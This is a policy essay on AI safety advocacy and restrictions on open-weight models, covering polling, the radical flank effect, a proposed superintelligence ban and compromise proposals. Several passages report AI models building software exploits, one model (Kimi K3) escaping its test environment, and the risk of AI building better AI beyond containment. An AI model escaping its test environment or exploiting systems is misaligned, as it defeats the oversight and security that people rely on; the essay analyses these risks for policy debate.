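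Anthropic was evaluating a competitor's model, and its comparison favoured its own products. CAISI's separate assessment makes the finding about GLM-5.3's abilities harder to dismiss as marketing, but the only source for the comparison with Claude is Anthropic. Developers who already suspected the company's motives would have found a government tester more persuasive.

Nathan Lambert's reaction shows what can change such a developer's mind. He had co-written the op-ed against banning open-source AI, and his newsletter, Interconnects AI, signed the July letter. In the autumn, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Claude Mythos with open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". This was followed by a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called Black October.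 Researchers at Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view "but I'm nervous about it". He thought he should have given more credit to the safety advocates who had predicted a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. Events had shaken his confidence within weeks, which years of argument about open-weight risks had failed to do. This is only one case, and the link between GLM-5.3 and the October flaws is uncertain, but his change of mood is what Alexander's advice to wait would lead one to expect.

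Lambert also complained that safety advocates' exaggerated language had spread to the federal government and helped persuade officials that Mythos was a cyber weapon. He quoted the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said the model would be "an actual disaster" in criminals' hands. If Lambert is right, safety advocates influence restrictions on open weights more than the events of July suggest, but only indirectly. They can frighten security officials without controlling how they respond, and the officials may prefer to ban Chinese products.

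### From a ban to a disclosure rule

The New York Times reported that the administration shelved the idea of a ban after the industry's outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no harsh measures before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. In early August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the limits on Chinese models were still being negotiated, separately from the new federal scheme for testing frontier models.

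Xi's visit ended without a ban on Chinese open-weight models. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the US had not added any Chinese developer of open models to the Entity List over distillation. He described a policy of procurement limits, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. In November the administration restricted China's remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). This restriction was close to what Amodei had asked for in July.

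| Measure | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List | Considered in 2025 and again in 2026, not adopted |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July, not imposed |
| Barring American cloud companies from dealing with the developers | Discussed in July, not adopted |
| Making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
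| Limiting China's remote access to American chips | Adopted in November |

Under the disclosure plan, a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, would have to say so on its website. Three people told Reuters that officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. This suggests that objections from industry and Beijing mattered most. Nobody in the Reuters report mentions academics or civil-liberties groups, although they too would have benefited from the lack of new restrictions.

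Republicans in Congress wanted more. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report with the House select committee on China. The chairmen compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone companies installed and Congress later had to pay to remove. They found that American businesses already used the models widely because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones.

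Their first recommendation was to build an American alternative, because the United States had no open-weight model that could compete on price and performance. The July letter had also urged the country to lead in open weights. If the government follows this advice, it will respond to Kimi K3 by helping American companies publish stronger models, the opposite of what people who oppose every frontier open-weight release want.

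## Does a clear, uncompromising demand win more public support?

Technology companies got most of what they wanted in the summer of 2026 by lobbying officials, which they do far better than a volunteer movement can. Some safety advocates conclude that they should worry less about industry and experts and more about voters, who they think respond best to a blunt demand. If these advocates are right, the allies a movement loses by opposing every frontier open-weight release may matter less than the public support it gains.

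### The case for asking for everything

Most people will hear only a sentence or two about any AI policy, which is enough to convey "don't build superintelligence" but not a scheme of capability thresholds, audits and staged releases. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls in about thirty words for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. A group with such different politics would have struggled to agree on the details of an audit scheme.

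Blanket opposition to open weights is similarly simple. Under conditional release, somebody has to design the tests, run them and decide what counts as passing, and a company can dispute each step. A ban on publishing any frontier model's weights leaves much less to dispute. It is also harder to weaken unnoticed, because campaigners can easily tell whether a bill still contains it.

In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Gretta Duleba (2024) explained why MIRI prefers bluntness. She wrote that it wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it hoped to shatter the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider respectable, while other groups were trying to shift it. She thought legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superhuman AI could kill everyone, including their own children. By this reasoning, legislators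 who hear safety advocates ask for a reporting requirement will assume the danger is modest.

Advocates who expect to compromise may also get more by asking for more at the start. In *First Offers as Anchors* (2001), the psychologists Adam Galinsky and Thomas Mussweiler found that negotiators who made the first offer usually got a better price, because the final price tended to end up closer to that offer. A movement that first demands a ban might therefore settle for mandatory testing, rather than the voluntary code it might have accepted if it had started by asking for mandatory testing.

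How much a movement needs elite allies may depend on whether the public already agrees with it. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argues that advocates worry too much about which politicians take up their cause. When a position is popular, he says, a partisan who adopts it looks better and the position looks no worse. He points out that Trump retreated on two unpopular policies, tariffs and the federal occupation of Minneapolis, under fiercely partisan criticism. Criticism of Joe Biden's unpopular border policy did not make him want a looser border. And when Senator Bernie Sanders opposed Flock's surveillance cameras, many right-wing accounts shared his post, saying they disliked him but agreed.

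Lovely thinks Trump may be the only person whose decision is both necessary and sufficient for a pause on frontier AI. Persuading him to do something he expects to hurt the stock market would take a lot of public pressure, so advocates need help from everyone with a large audience, and most of the largest audiences are partisan. For the same reason, Lovely favours funding right-wing groups that worry about AI. He does not discuss open weights, but his argument suggests that if voters dislike powerful AI enough, a safety law may not need the support of the professors and programmers.

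### Candour and its audience

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, makes a different argument for bluntness. He criticizes effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation and that funded much of the early work on AI safety. In a post on X, he accused effective altruists of managing how their statements about AI would sound instead of saying what they thought. He complained that they play down their fears to look respectable and to save influence for a better moment, and that they have repeatedly guessed wrong about what the public will tolerate.

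Bensinger thinks that specialists who shade the truth for strategic reasons do damage even when the strategy works. The public relies on specialists to say what they believe, or at least to have easily understood motives, such as wanting money or wanting the Democrats to win. If many of the specialists are shading the truth for complicated reasons, nobody else can work out what is going on. He also thinks the caution is unnecessary, because governments often ban things that are much less dangerous than superintelligence, and because most people outside the field react sensibly when he and his colleagues describe the risks to them.

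Scott Alexander replied that the people Bensinger criticised had not hidden much. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of the funder Open Philanthropy, had publicly put the chance of disaster at 50 percent, and Dario Amodei had given a 25 percent chance that things would go very badly. Neither called for an immediate worldwide halt, and Alexander said this was because they did not believe in one. He also doubted the precedents, because he knew of no government that had banned something as valuable and as far along as AI competently enough for the method to work here.

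Alexander also accused MIRI and some PauseAI members of sabotaging everyone else's strategies. He thinks the movement should try many at once because any of them may fail. He often hears from people who were put off by MIRI and took AI risk seriously only after reading something gentler. He added that MIRI's frank early talk about superintelligence had helped interest investors and future lab founders in building it, because they paid more attention to the claim that it would be enormously powerful than to the warning.

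Bensinger and Alexander are each describing the people they happen to meet. Bensinger's listeners and Alexander's readers are different groups, and neither man counted how many people each style won or lost. Another researcher in the discussion thought Alexander blamed MIRI too much, because most of the people Amodei needs to convince have never heard of MIRI and doubt the danger simply because it sounds implausible.

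Candour is a reason to oppose every frontier open-weight release only for people who think no frontier model should be open, and few people in the movement have said they think that. For the rest, candour means saying that they would accept open release under certain conditions. If both groups stated their views plainly, safety legislation could even lose fewer allies, because developers who suspect that every moderate safety group secretly wants a ban would have better evidence of which groups do.

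ControlAI's record in Britain also complicates the case for blunt demands. The group tells members of Parliament openly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and by December 2025 more than a hundred British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. But the statement they supported asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, not a ban. ControlAI seems to have combined an alarming message with a moderate request. This is some evidence that legislators will tolerate an alarming message, but it does not show that they would sign a stricter statement.

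### What voters choose when they have a choice

Asking people whether they support a ban measures something different from asking them to choose between a ban and another policy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) took the second approach, offering respondents policies in pairs with the strongest objection to each. The institute, whose polls safety advocates often cite, surveyed 1,007 likely American voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points.

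One policy would require companies to adopt safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to keep the models from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. Another would impose no regulation and hold users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The third would temporarily ban any system more powerful than today's, until research proved such systems safe.

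| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban is three times as high in the last row as in the row above it. The institute thinks this shows voters rejecting unregulated AI more than wanting prohibition, and the answers to its questions about data centres support that reading. 57 percent of voters wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was building it with no AI rules, compared with 38 percent when the alternative included guardrails and job protections.

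Some of the results favor people who want a ban. If Congress had to choose between a ban and nothing, the public would prefer the ban by more than three to one. Voters in the same survey also agreed, by 82 percent to 8, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Taken literally, that is a conditional ban, close to what the Future of Life Institute asks for. But this question offered no competing policy, and people answering surveys tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

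Who chooses the alternatives to a ban matters politically, because opponents can propose a mild federal standard rather than defend having no regulation at all. On these figures, about two thirds of the ban's supporters might then stop supporting it. A campaign for mandatory testing is harder to undercut in this way, because voters seem to notice when a rule has no force, at least when the question wording makes that clear. They preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24.

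A ban gets more support in polls that leave out the alternative. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) collects dozens of surveys, including a Future of Life Institute poll from October 2025 in which 64 percent of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants a crackdown, chose which results to include. Even so, in the Future of Life Institute poll only 17 percent thought that "expert-level AI" should never be developed, while 40 percent would stop it until it was proven safe and controllable, so most people who want to stop it apparently want to do so conditionally.

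Two other surveys from the summer also found that regulation is popular, but neither tested support for a ban. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June. Eighty-nine percent wanted companies to be required to publish their safety-test results, the same share wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between mid-June and mid-July, using a panel recruited by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than an open online panel. Sixty-eight percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Among Republicans, 58 percent said it had done too little.

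### The question that pollsters leave out

None of these surveys included a question about whether developers should be allowed to publish a model's weights, and a recent national poll on that question is hard to find. General support for regulation doesn't show what the public thinks about releasing weights.

The closest question in Public Citizen's collection comes from a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll. Three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach that would prevent "the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use" to racing ahead as fast as possible. The question concerns release, but people who favour publishing weights after a model passes its tests would answer it the same way as people who would never publish them. The same is true of Verasight's question about blocking risky systems, since both groups would want the government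 to be able to block a dangerous model.

Distrust of AI companies could also lead people to either support or oppose restrictions on open models. Verasight found that 43 percent thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. One distrustful person may want to stop Meta from publishing a dangerous model. Another may like open models because they weaken OpenAI and Anthropic, and may see a campaign against open models as more industry self-interest. Their answers to a question about regulating "AI companies" would not reveal this difference.

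Many respondents would also have no settled opinion. When Verasight asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge whether a model was safe, 56 percent said they did not know enough to say. Fewer still are likely to have thought about downloadable weights, so the result would depend largely on the wording. People would oppose open release if the question mentioned terrorists and support it if the question mentioned hospitals keeping their patients' data private.

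A useful poll would explain in a sentence what weights are, then offer three policies: never publishing frontier weights, publishing them after safety tests, and leaving the decision to developers. It would present each policy with the best objection to it, as the AI Policy Institute's survey did. The pollster could also drop the testing option for half the sample to see where its supporters went. If the results followed the June pattern, testing would probably win and a complete ban might still beat leaving the decision to developers, but this is a guess, since voters have not answered this question.

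### Do radicals help moderates?

An unpopular demand can still be useful if it makes a movement's moderates seem reasonable by comparison, but it may also discredit the whole movement. Both outcomes are known as radical flank effects. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found a positive effect, as donations to moderate civil-rights organisations rose in the 1960s when more militant groups became prominent. Many other things were changing in those years, though, so the militants may not have been the cause.

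Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was, treating its agenda separately from its tactics. They then measured support for the moderates.

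Participants supported a moderate group more when a radical group was also present. The effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction, rather than from a radical agenda. These tactics made the moderates seem less extreme by comparison, so participants identified with the moderates more and supported them more.

This finding weakens the case for using the radical flank effect to defend a strict policy demand. Opposing every frontier open-weight release is a radical agenda, but its supporters mostly pursue it by ordinary means such as essays, consultations and the occasional peaceful protest. The study gives the least reason to expect a benefit from that combination. Damaging property to gain the benefit would also be a bad idea. People might get hurt, and the experiments measured what participants thought of a group described to them briefly, not how legislators respond to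 an attack on a company.

Peaceful disruption may be enough to increase support for moderate groups. In *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week disrupting the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and support it more. Awareness was not randomly assigned, so this is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments, but it comes from a real campaign. Again, the radical element was a tactic, as activists climbed the gantries over the motorway and stopped traffic.

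The effect also depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. The experiments named a moderate group and a radical one and described each separately. In AI debates, critics routinely lump everyone together as "doomers", and they wrongly accused the sponsors of SB 1047 of banning open source. If an open-source developer can't tell MIRI from a senator who wants incident reports, MIRI's demands may make the senator look worse.

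The researchers studied members of the public rather than the potential allies whose support is in question here, and most participants had nothing to lose if the animal-rights movement won. Someone whose research depends on downloading models could lose a good deal if open-weight releases were blocked. Strict demands could therefore improve moderate safety groups' standing with the public but damage it with the academics and developers they want as witnesses, though no experiment has tested this.

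### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act brought an uncompromising demand to Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on the 23rd. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presented it as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

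The bill is more complicated than its slogan. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level ability or better across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules, after which any company building or selling such systems would need a charter. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that developers would have to submit plans before starting work and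 get approval before public deployment.

The bill's sponsors are targeting superintelligence, not open weights, but its pause would also affect open models, mainly the largest. DeepSeek's R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 all used less training compute than the 10^25 limit, so developers could still build models on that scale. Meta could not train another model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times the limit.

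A less prominent part of the bill, which lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", would reach much further. Nobody could "develop, possess, fund, or deploy" a system with even one of them, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The characteristics include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and getting around restrictions to hack into computers. GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, can build complete software exploits without human help. If a court decided that this ability met the hacking description, an American who has a copy of the model could be breaking the law.

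Banning possession goes further than blanket opposition to open releases, which concerns only what developers publish. It is also the kind of rule that most worries civil libertarians, because enforcing it requires surveillance. The phrase "can easily be modified" could matter too, because the developer of an open model, unlike a closed company, cannot point to safeguards that stand between its users and a dangerous ability.

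Reason, a libertarian magazine, mainly objects that the bill would outlaw AI systems that people already use. One of the bill's precursor characteristics is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The evaluation group METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is debatable whether that speedup counts as "greatly", but the bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also objects that the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

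The first complaint is correct about what the text says. Sanders might well accept it, since he has said that when people race towards a cliff "you hit the brakes". It is harder to reconcile with Casar's assurance to reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Someone who heard only the slogan would probably think the bill banned a future technology, and might feel misled to learn that it could cover a model released in August.

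Reason's opposition, though, is weak evidence about whether an uncompromising demand loses allies, because the magazine's publisher was never likely to support a binding safety law. The Alliance for Secure AI's reaction is better evidence. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wants an enforceable agreement between the United States and China to end the AI race. He told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but that the problem needed "a more measured approach". The sponsors' position gave him an opportunity to look moderate, and groups like his should benefit if the radical flank effect works for policy demands. But the sponsors had failed to win over an organisation that shares their main fear.

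The bill attracted some people whom a narrower one might not have. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. But according to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on far weaker AI rules. It had not become law by early December, and it will die if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

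By November Casar had moved to a smaller proposal. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might even win some Republican support. Advocates of starting with an extreme demand and following it with a more acceptable one could take this as their strategy working. It could equally be an ordinary retreat from a bill that was not advancing. The two explanations could be told apart only if Republicans backed the smaller bill and said they did so because the larger one had alarmed them.

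Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments suggest a reason to doubt the bargaining argument. The first offer lost its effect when the other side concentrated on its own goals or on what the person making the offer would do without a deal. Opponents of AI regulation are already in that position. The buyers and sellers in the experiments generally wanted to trade, but these opponents can accept having no new law, so they don't need to compromise with Sanders. The bargaining argument is stronger when the other side also needs a bill, as AI companies do when they want Congress to override state laws.

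A smaller bill against self-improvement would also leave open weights mostly unaffected, depending on how it defined self-improvement, because a ban on using AI to develop better AI would apply mainly inside the large laboratories. If the demand is eventually reduced to such a bill, the strict provisions on possession will have worried the owners of open models without becoming law.

### Agreeing with a pollster and changing a vote

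Public support for AI regulation is nearly as broad as support for wider background checks on gun buyers was in 2013, and legislators could ignore it just as easily. In polls that year, about nine in ten Americans supported wider checks. That April, 54 senators voted for a bill to expand them, six fewer than it needed to overcome a filibuster.

Legislators have to consider how many people will vote based on an issue, not only how many hold an opinion about it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 favour restricting open weights and 8,000 oppose it. If 1% of supporters and 20% of opponents would switch their votes over the issue, a legislator who backs the restriction gains 800 votes and loses 1,600, even though supporters outnumber opponents ten to one. Restrictions on open weights seem likely to produce this pattern, because the people who object often use open models every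 day, while most of the people who would approve have never heard of them.

The polls contain only hints about how strongly voters feel. In a January 2024 survey that Public Citizen lists, 76 percent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because of its risks. But respondents knew little else about these imaginary candidates, while real candidates also differ on abortion, taxes and party. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 74 percent expected AI to become a more important political issue, but this does not show that it would change their own votes.

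Elections have not settled the question either. Alex Bores lost his New York primary after Leading the Future spent millions against him, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters could not choose between a candidate who wanted safety laws and one who did not.

People can feel quite differently about related issues. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people in February and March and again in the summer. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 percent, which is within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to building new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, and strong opposition rose from 31 to 44 percent.

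Opposition to data centres has united politicians who agree on almost nothing else. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon have joined forces against them. This is the best support for Lovely's view that an issue can stay popular despite its partisan backers. But people already felt strongly about data centres, which affect their electricity bills and which they can object to at planning meetings. Publishing a model's weights on Hugging Face has no comparable local effect.

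Lovely limits his claim to issues as prominent and popular as aggressive regulation of AI companies now is. It is not clear that opposition to open weights is as prominent or as popular. His examples also have other explanations. Trump suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025 after a sharp fall in the bond market, so partisan criticism was not the only pressure on him. The examples also all concern whether politicians back down from something unpopular, which is easier than getting Congress to pass a law. Trump was still denouncing a "globalist scheme to control" AI in the week that Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

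After a serious incident, such as criminals using an open model to shut down a hospital network, far more than one supporter in a hundred might soon vote on the issue, and legislators would no longer need computer scientists' support to act. Until then, supporters of a strict rule on open weights have to persuade legislators to risk opposing a minority that will almost certainly vote on the issue, on behalf of a majority that may not.

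## Which middle positions could hold a wider coalition together?

A safety law would be easier to pass if fewer daily users of open models had a reason to fight it. Several proposals try to limit the danger from powerful AI without banning every open frontier release. Legislators have voted on versions of only one of them, mandatory testing, so predictions about who would support the rest mostly rely on what people have said about other rules.

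### The same tests for open and closed models

Under equal testing, a law sets a capability level, and any model above it must pass safety tests before release, whether the developer plans to publish the weights or sell access. Amodei (2026) endorsed the idea in *Our position on open-weights models* but did not say what should happen to an open model that fails. MacCarthy thinks a review has no force unless the government bans the models that fail it. He points out that the open model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

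The Trump administration's voluntary review, by contrast, covers only closed models and evaluates their hacking skills before release, according to Tech Brew.

A closed model could pass a test that an open model with the same abilities would fail. Testers can examine the closed model as customers will use it, with its filters and refusals working, but they have to assume that someone will remove the open model's safeguards.

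Some supporters of open models therefore regard the proposal as a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". The software developer Xe Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, wrote that advocating "what amounts to a ban" is advocating a ban. Their criticism is fair only for models above the threshold.

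MacCarthy also quotes and answers the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run the models on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which ordinary businesses don't use.

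That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to keep a dangerous model out of common use. It is less reassuring about a small group planning an attack, which needs only one copy and could rent computers abroad to run it. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies are the main gap, and wants to close it by cooperating with China and making safety tests a condition of selling in the American market. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

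Safety advocates worry instead that testers can find only the abilities they know how to bring out. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Early the next year, researchers showed that about a thousand worked examples were enough to teach an existing open model to reason at length, which made it much better at hard problems. When someone discovers such a method, a company can retest its closed model and change it. If a model passed its tests and its weights are already public, the company can't recall them after a bad retest.

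Equal testing of open and closed models could probably win over many academics and the ACLU, which already wants audits of both. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called Anthropic's position defensible in principle. CDT would be harder to persuade, because requiring an agency to approve each release creates a licence to publish, the kind of rule CDT thinks courts are most likely to strike down. A bill could reduce that problem by letting developers publish unless the agency persuades a judge that a model failed its tests. Libertarian think tanks would mostly oppose any compulsory testing.

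### Several levels of access

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers instead of a single pass mark. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to write the thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They recommend safety cases, in which a developer states exactly what it believes is safe about a model, gives its evidence and explains how the evidence supports the claim.

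Anyone could still download most models. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, through an application process like the UK Biobank's for genetic and health records. Other researchers could run experiments in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the raw weights. The thresholds could move as safeguards and society's defences improved.

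Each company now sets its own safety standards for releasing models. In 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with weapons. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues admit that these benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is stronger evidence that standards are inconsistent than that R1 was dangerous.

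OpenAI was more careful with gpt-oss. Before publishing the weights, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the fine-tuned model was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticizes this standard as a "moving target". Every release adds to what is already available, so the least careful developer gradually sets the limit for everyone.

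Academics would gain most from a tiered system because the middle levels exist largely for them. Start-ups and volunteers would gain much less, since few could qualify as credentialed researchers. Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will fit no safe tier, "leaving most of the world without access to them", and answer that this may be the safest course. Start-ups and volunteers might notice that sentence, and a critic could quote it as proof of an eventual ban.

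Safety advocates can object to the middle tier too. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on 4chan. A leak from a medical database harms the people whose records it contains, but the database can go on vetting applicants. Vetting can't restrict access to model weights that are already public. Sandboxes are therefore safer, but less useful to researchers who want to fine-tune a model freely.

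### A fixed delay before publication

Richard Ngo has suggested a waiting period, which he credits to the AI researcher Sam Marks. A developer would let defenders use a finished model for a set time, perhaps through an online service, before publishing the weights. The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first. Google's Project Zero, for example, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly.

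Marks and Ngo differ over the length of the delay. Ngo wants it fixed in advance because he thinks red tape and special interests could otherwise extend it indefinitely. He also proposed the rule only for a time when open models looked likely to catch up with closed ones. When he wrote, open models naturally lagged by roughly a year or two, which he thought was about right. AISI now estimates that the lag in hacking skills is four to seven months, so his condition is closer to being met.

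Z.ai voluntarily held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The wave of critical flaws in October suggests that two weeks may be far too short, although nobody has established how much the model contributed. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were strained. A longer delay helps only if the right people get early access. The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, complains that open-source maintainers outside the special cyber programmes can't find all the flaws they otherwise could.

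A short, automatic wait before release would probably divide open developers least, because they would know the release date and officials could not block it. EFF and CDT might tolerate the wait, although it would still restrict speech before publication if weights count as speech. However, a three-month delay would again benefit closed companies, because an open model six months behind theirs would fall nine months behind, and customers might not wait.

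The delay also does much less to reduce biological risks, where, as Amodei argued, defences take years. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that later progress in safety doesn't apply to old models, and that some of their abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, will be as deadly in 2035 as today. If a model could help start a pandemic, publishing its weights in March instead of January would change little.

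### Research without a download

Academics need to see inside models, but they don't always need their own copy of the weights. Under supervised access, a company keeps the weights and runs researchers' code on its own machines. The code records or changes the model's internal numbers and returns the results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, already runs experiments like these remotely on large open models for researchers who can't afford the hardware.

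Companies have also begun to give some outsiders access. According to Gold's *An open letter to Dario* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to embedding third-party evaluators. Evaluators look for dangers and have no particular reason to study other questions that interest academics, so academics would need a separate programme. An independent body, such as a national science agency, would have to choose the projects, given CDT's warning about companies that block critical research.

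A law that guaranteed such access could win over many interpretability researchers. It would do little for James Landay, who also wants training data, or for academics who want to build on a model rather than examine it. The ACLU might value the outside audits it would make possible. Start-ups, volunteers and EFF would gain almost nothing from it.

Few safety advocates would object, because the weights would not be released. They might reasonably doubt whether the support of one friendly group justifies the effort of designing and policing the system. But this is the only proposal here compatible with opposing every open-weight release, so someone who thinks no frontier weights should ever be public has a particular reason to support it.

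### Paying for safer open models

Hedlin proposes that the federal government promise to pay American companies for open frontier models that meet set performance and safety standards. The government would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. He thinks the sum would have to be tens of billions of dollars, since some open developers struggle to raise money for a product they give away.

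His other suggestions cost less. Agencies that benefit from running their own models could favour secure American open models, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. Companies with closed models could sell distillation rights, letting American open-model developers legally train on the outputs of the best closed models. Brookings supports the same general strategy and compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less innovation in the United States.

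Paying developers to release open models that meet safety standards has a legal and political advantage over prohibition. A developer who dislikes the standards can refuse the money and still publish, so the free-speech problem mostly disappears. If nobody can build an open model that meets the standards, the government pays nothing.

Developers, academics and large companies such as Nvidia would have good reasons to support this. Free-market groups probably wouldn't support it, given the price. Stout argues that if customers leave expensive closed models for free ones, they have decided that the best models aren't worth the premium. Someone who reasons this way would presumably not want Washington to influence that choice with tens of billions of dollars. R Street has supported narrower public investment in ways to check models for tampering.

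Safety advocates can reply that "safer" may not mean much when guardrails are easy to remove, and *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* adds that many open developers include few guardrails to begin with. The money could still fund useful research into leaving dangerous abilities out of a model, but it would not stop a developer who ignored the offer and published a more dangerous one.

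### Limiting frontier development and leaving open weights alone

In a November 2026 LessWrong post, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argued that the movement should ask for one specific thing, a halt to frontier AI development. danielms sees the main danger as AI systems building better AI systems until nobody can contain them, and argues that current open models aren't capable enough to start that process and that the companies using them lack the computing power. danielms also argues that the closed companies' internal systems are far ahead, probably by a growing margin. danielms discloses at the top of the post that they work for a company that serves open models.

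The author suggests the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act as a way to enact the demand, but the bill bans possessing some models, which shows how hard it is to keep the demand specific. A bill that matched the argument would regulate training but not possession.

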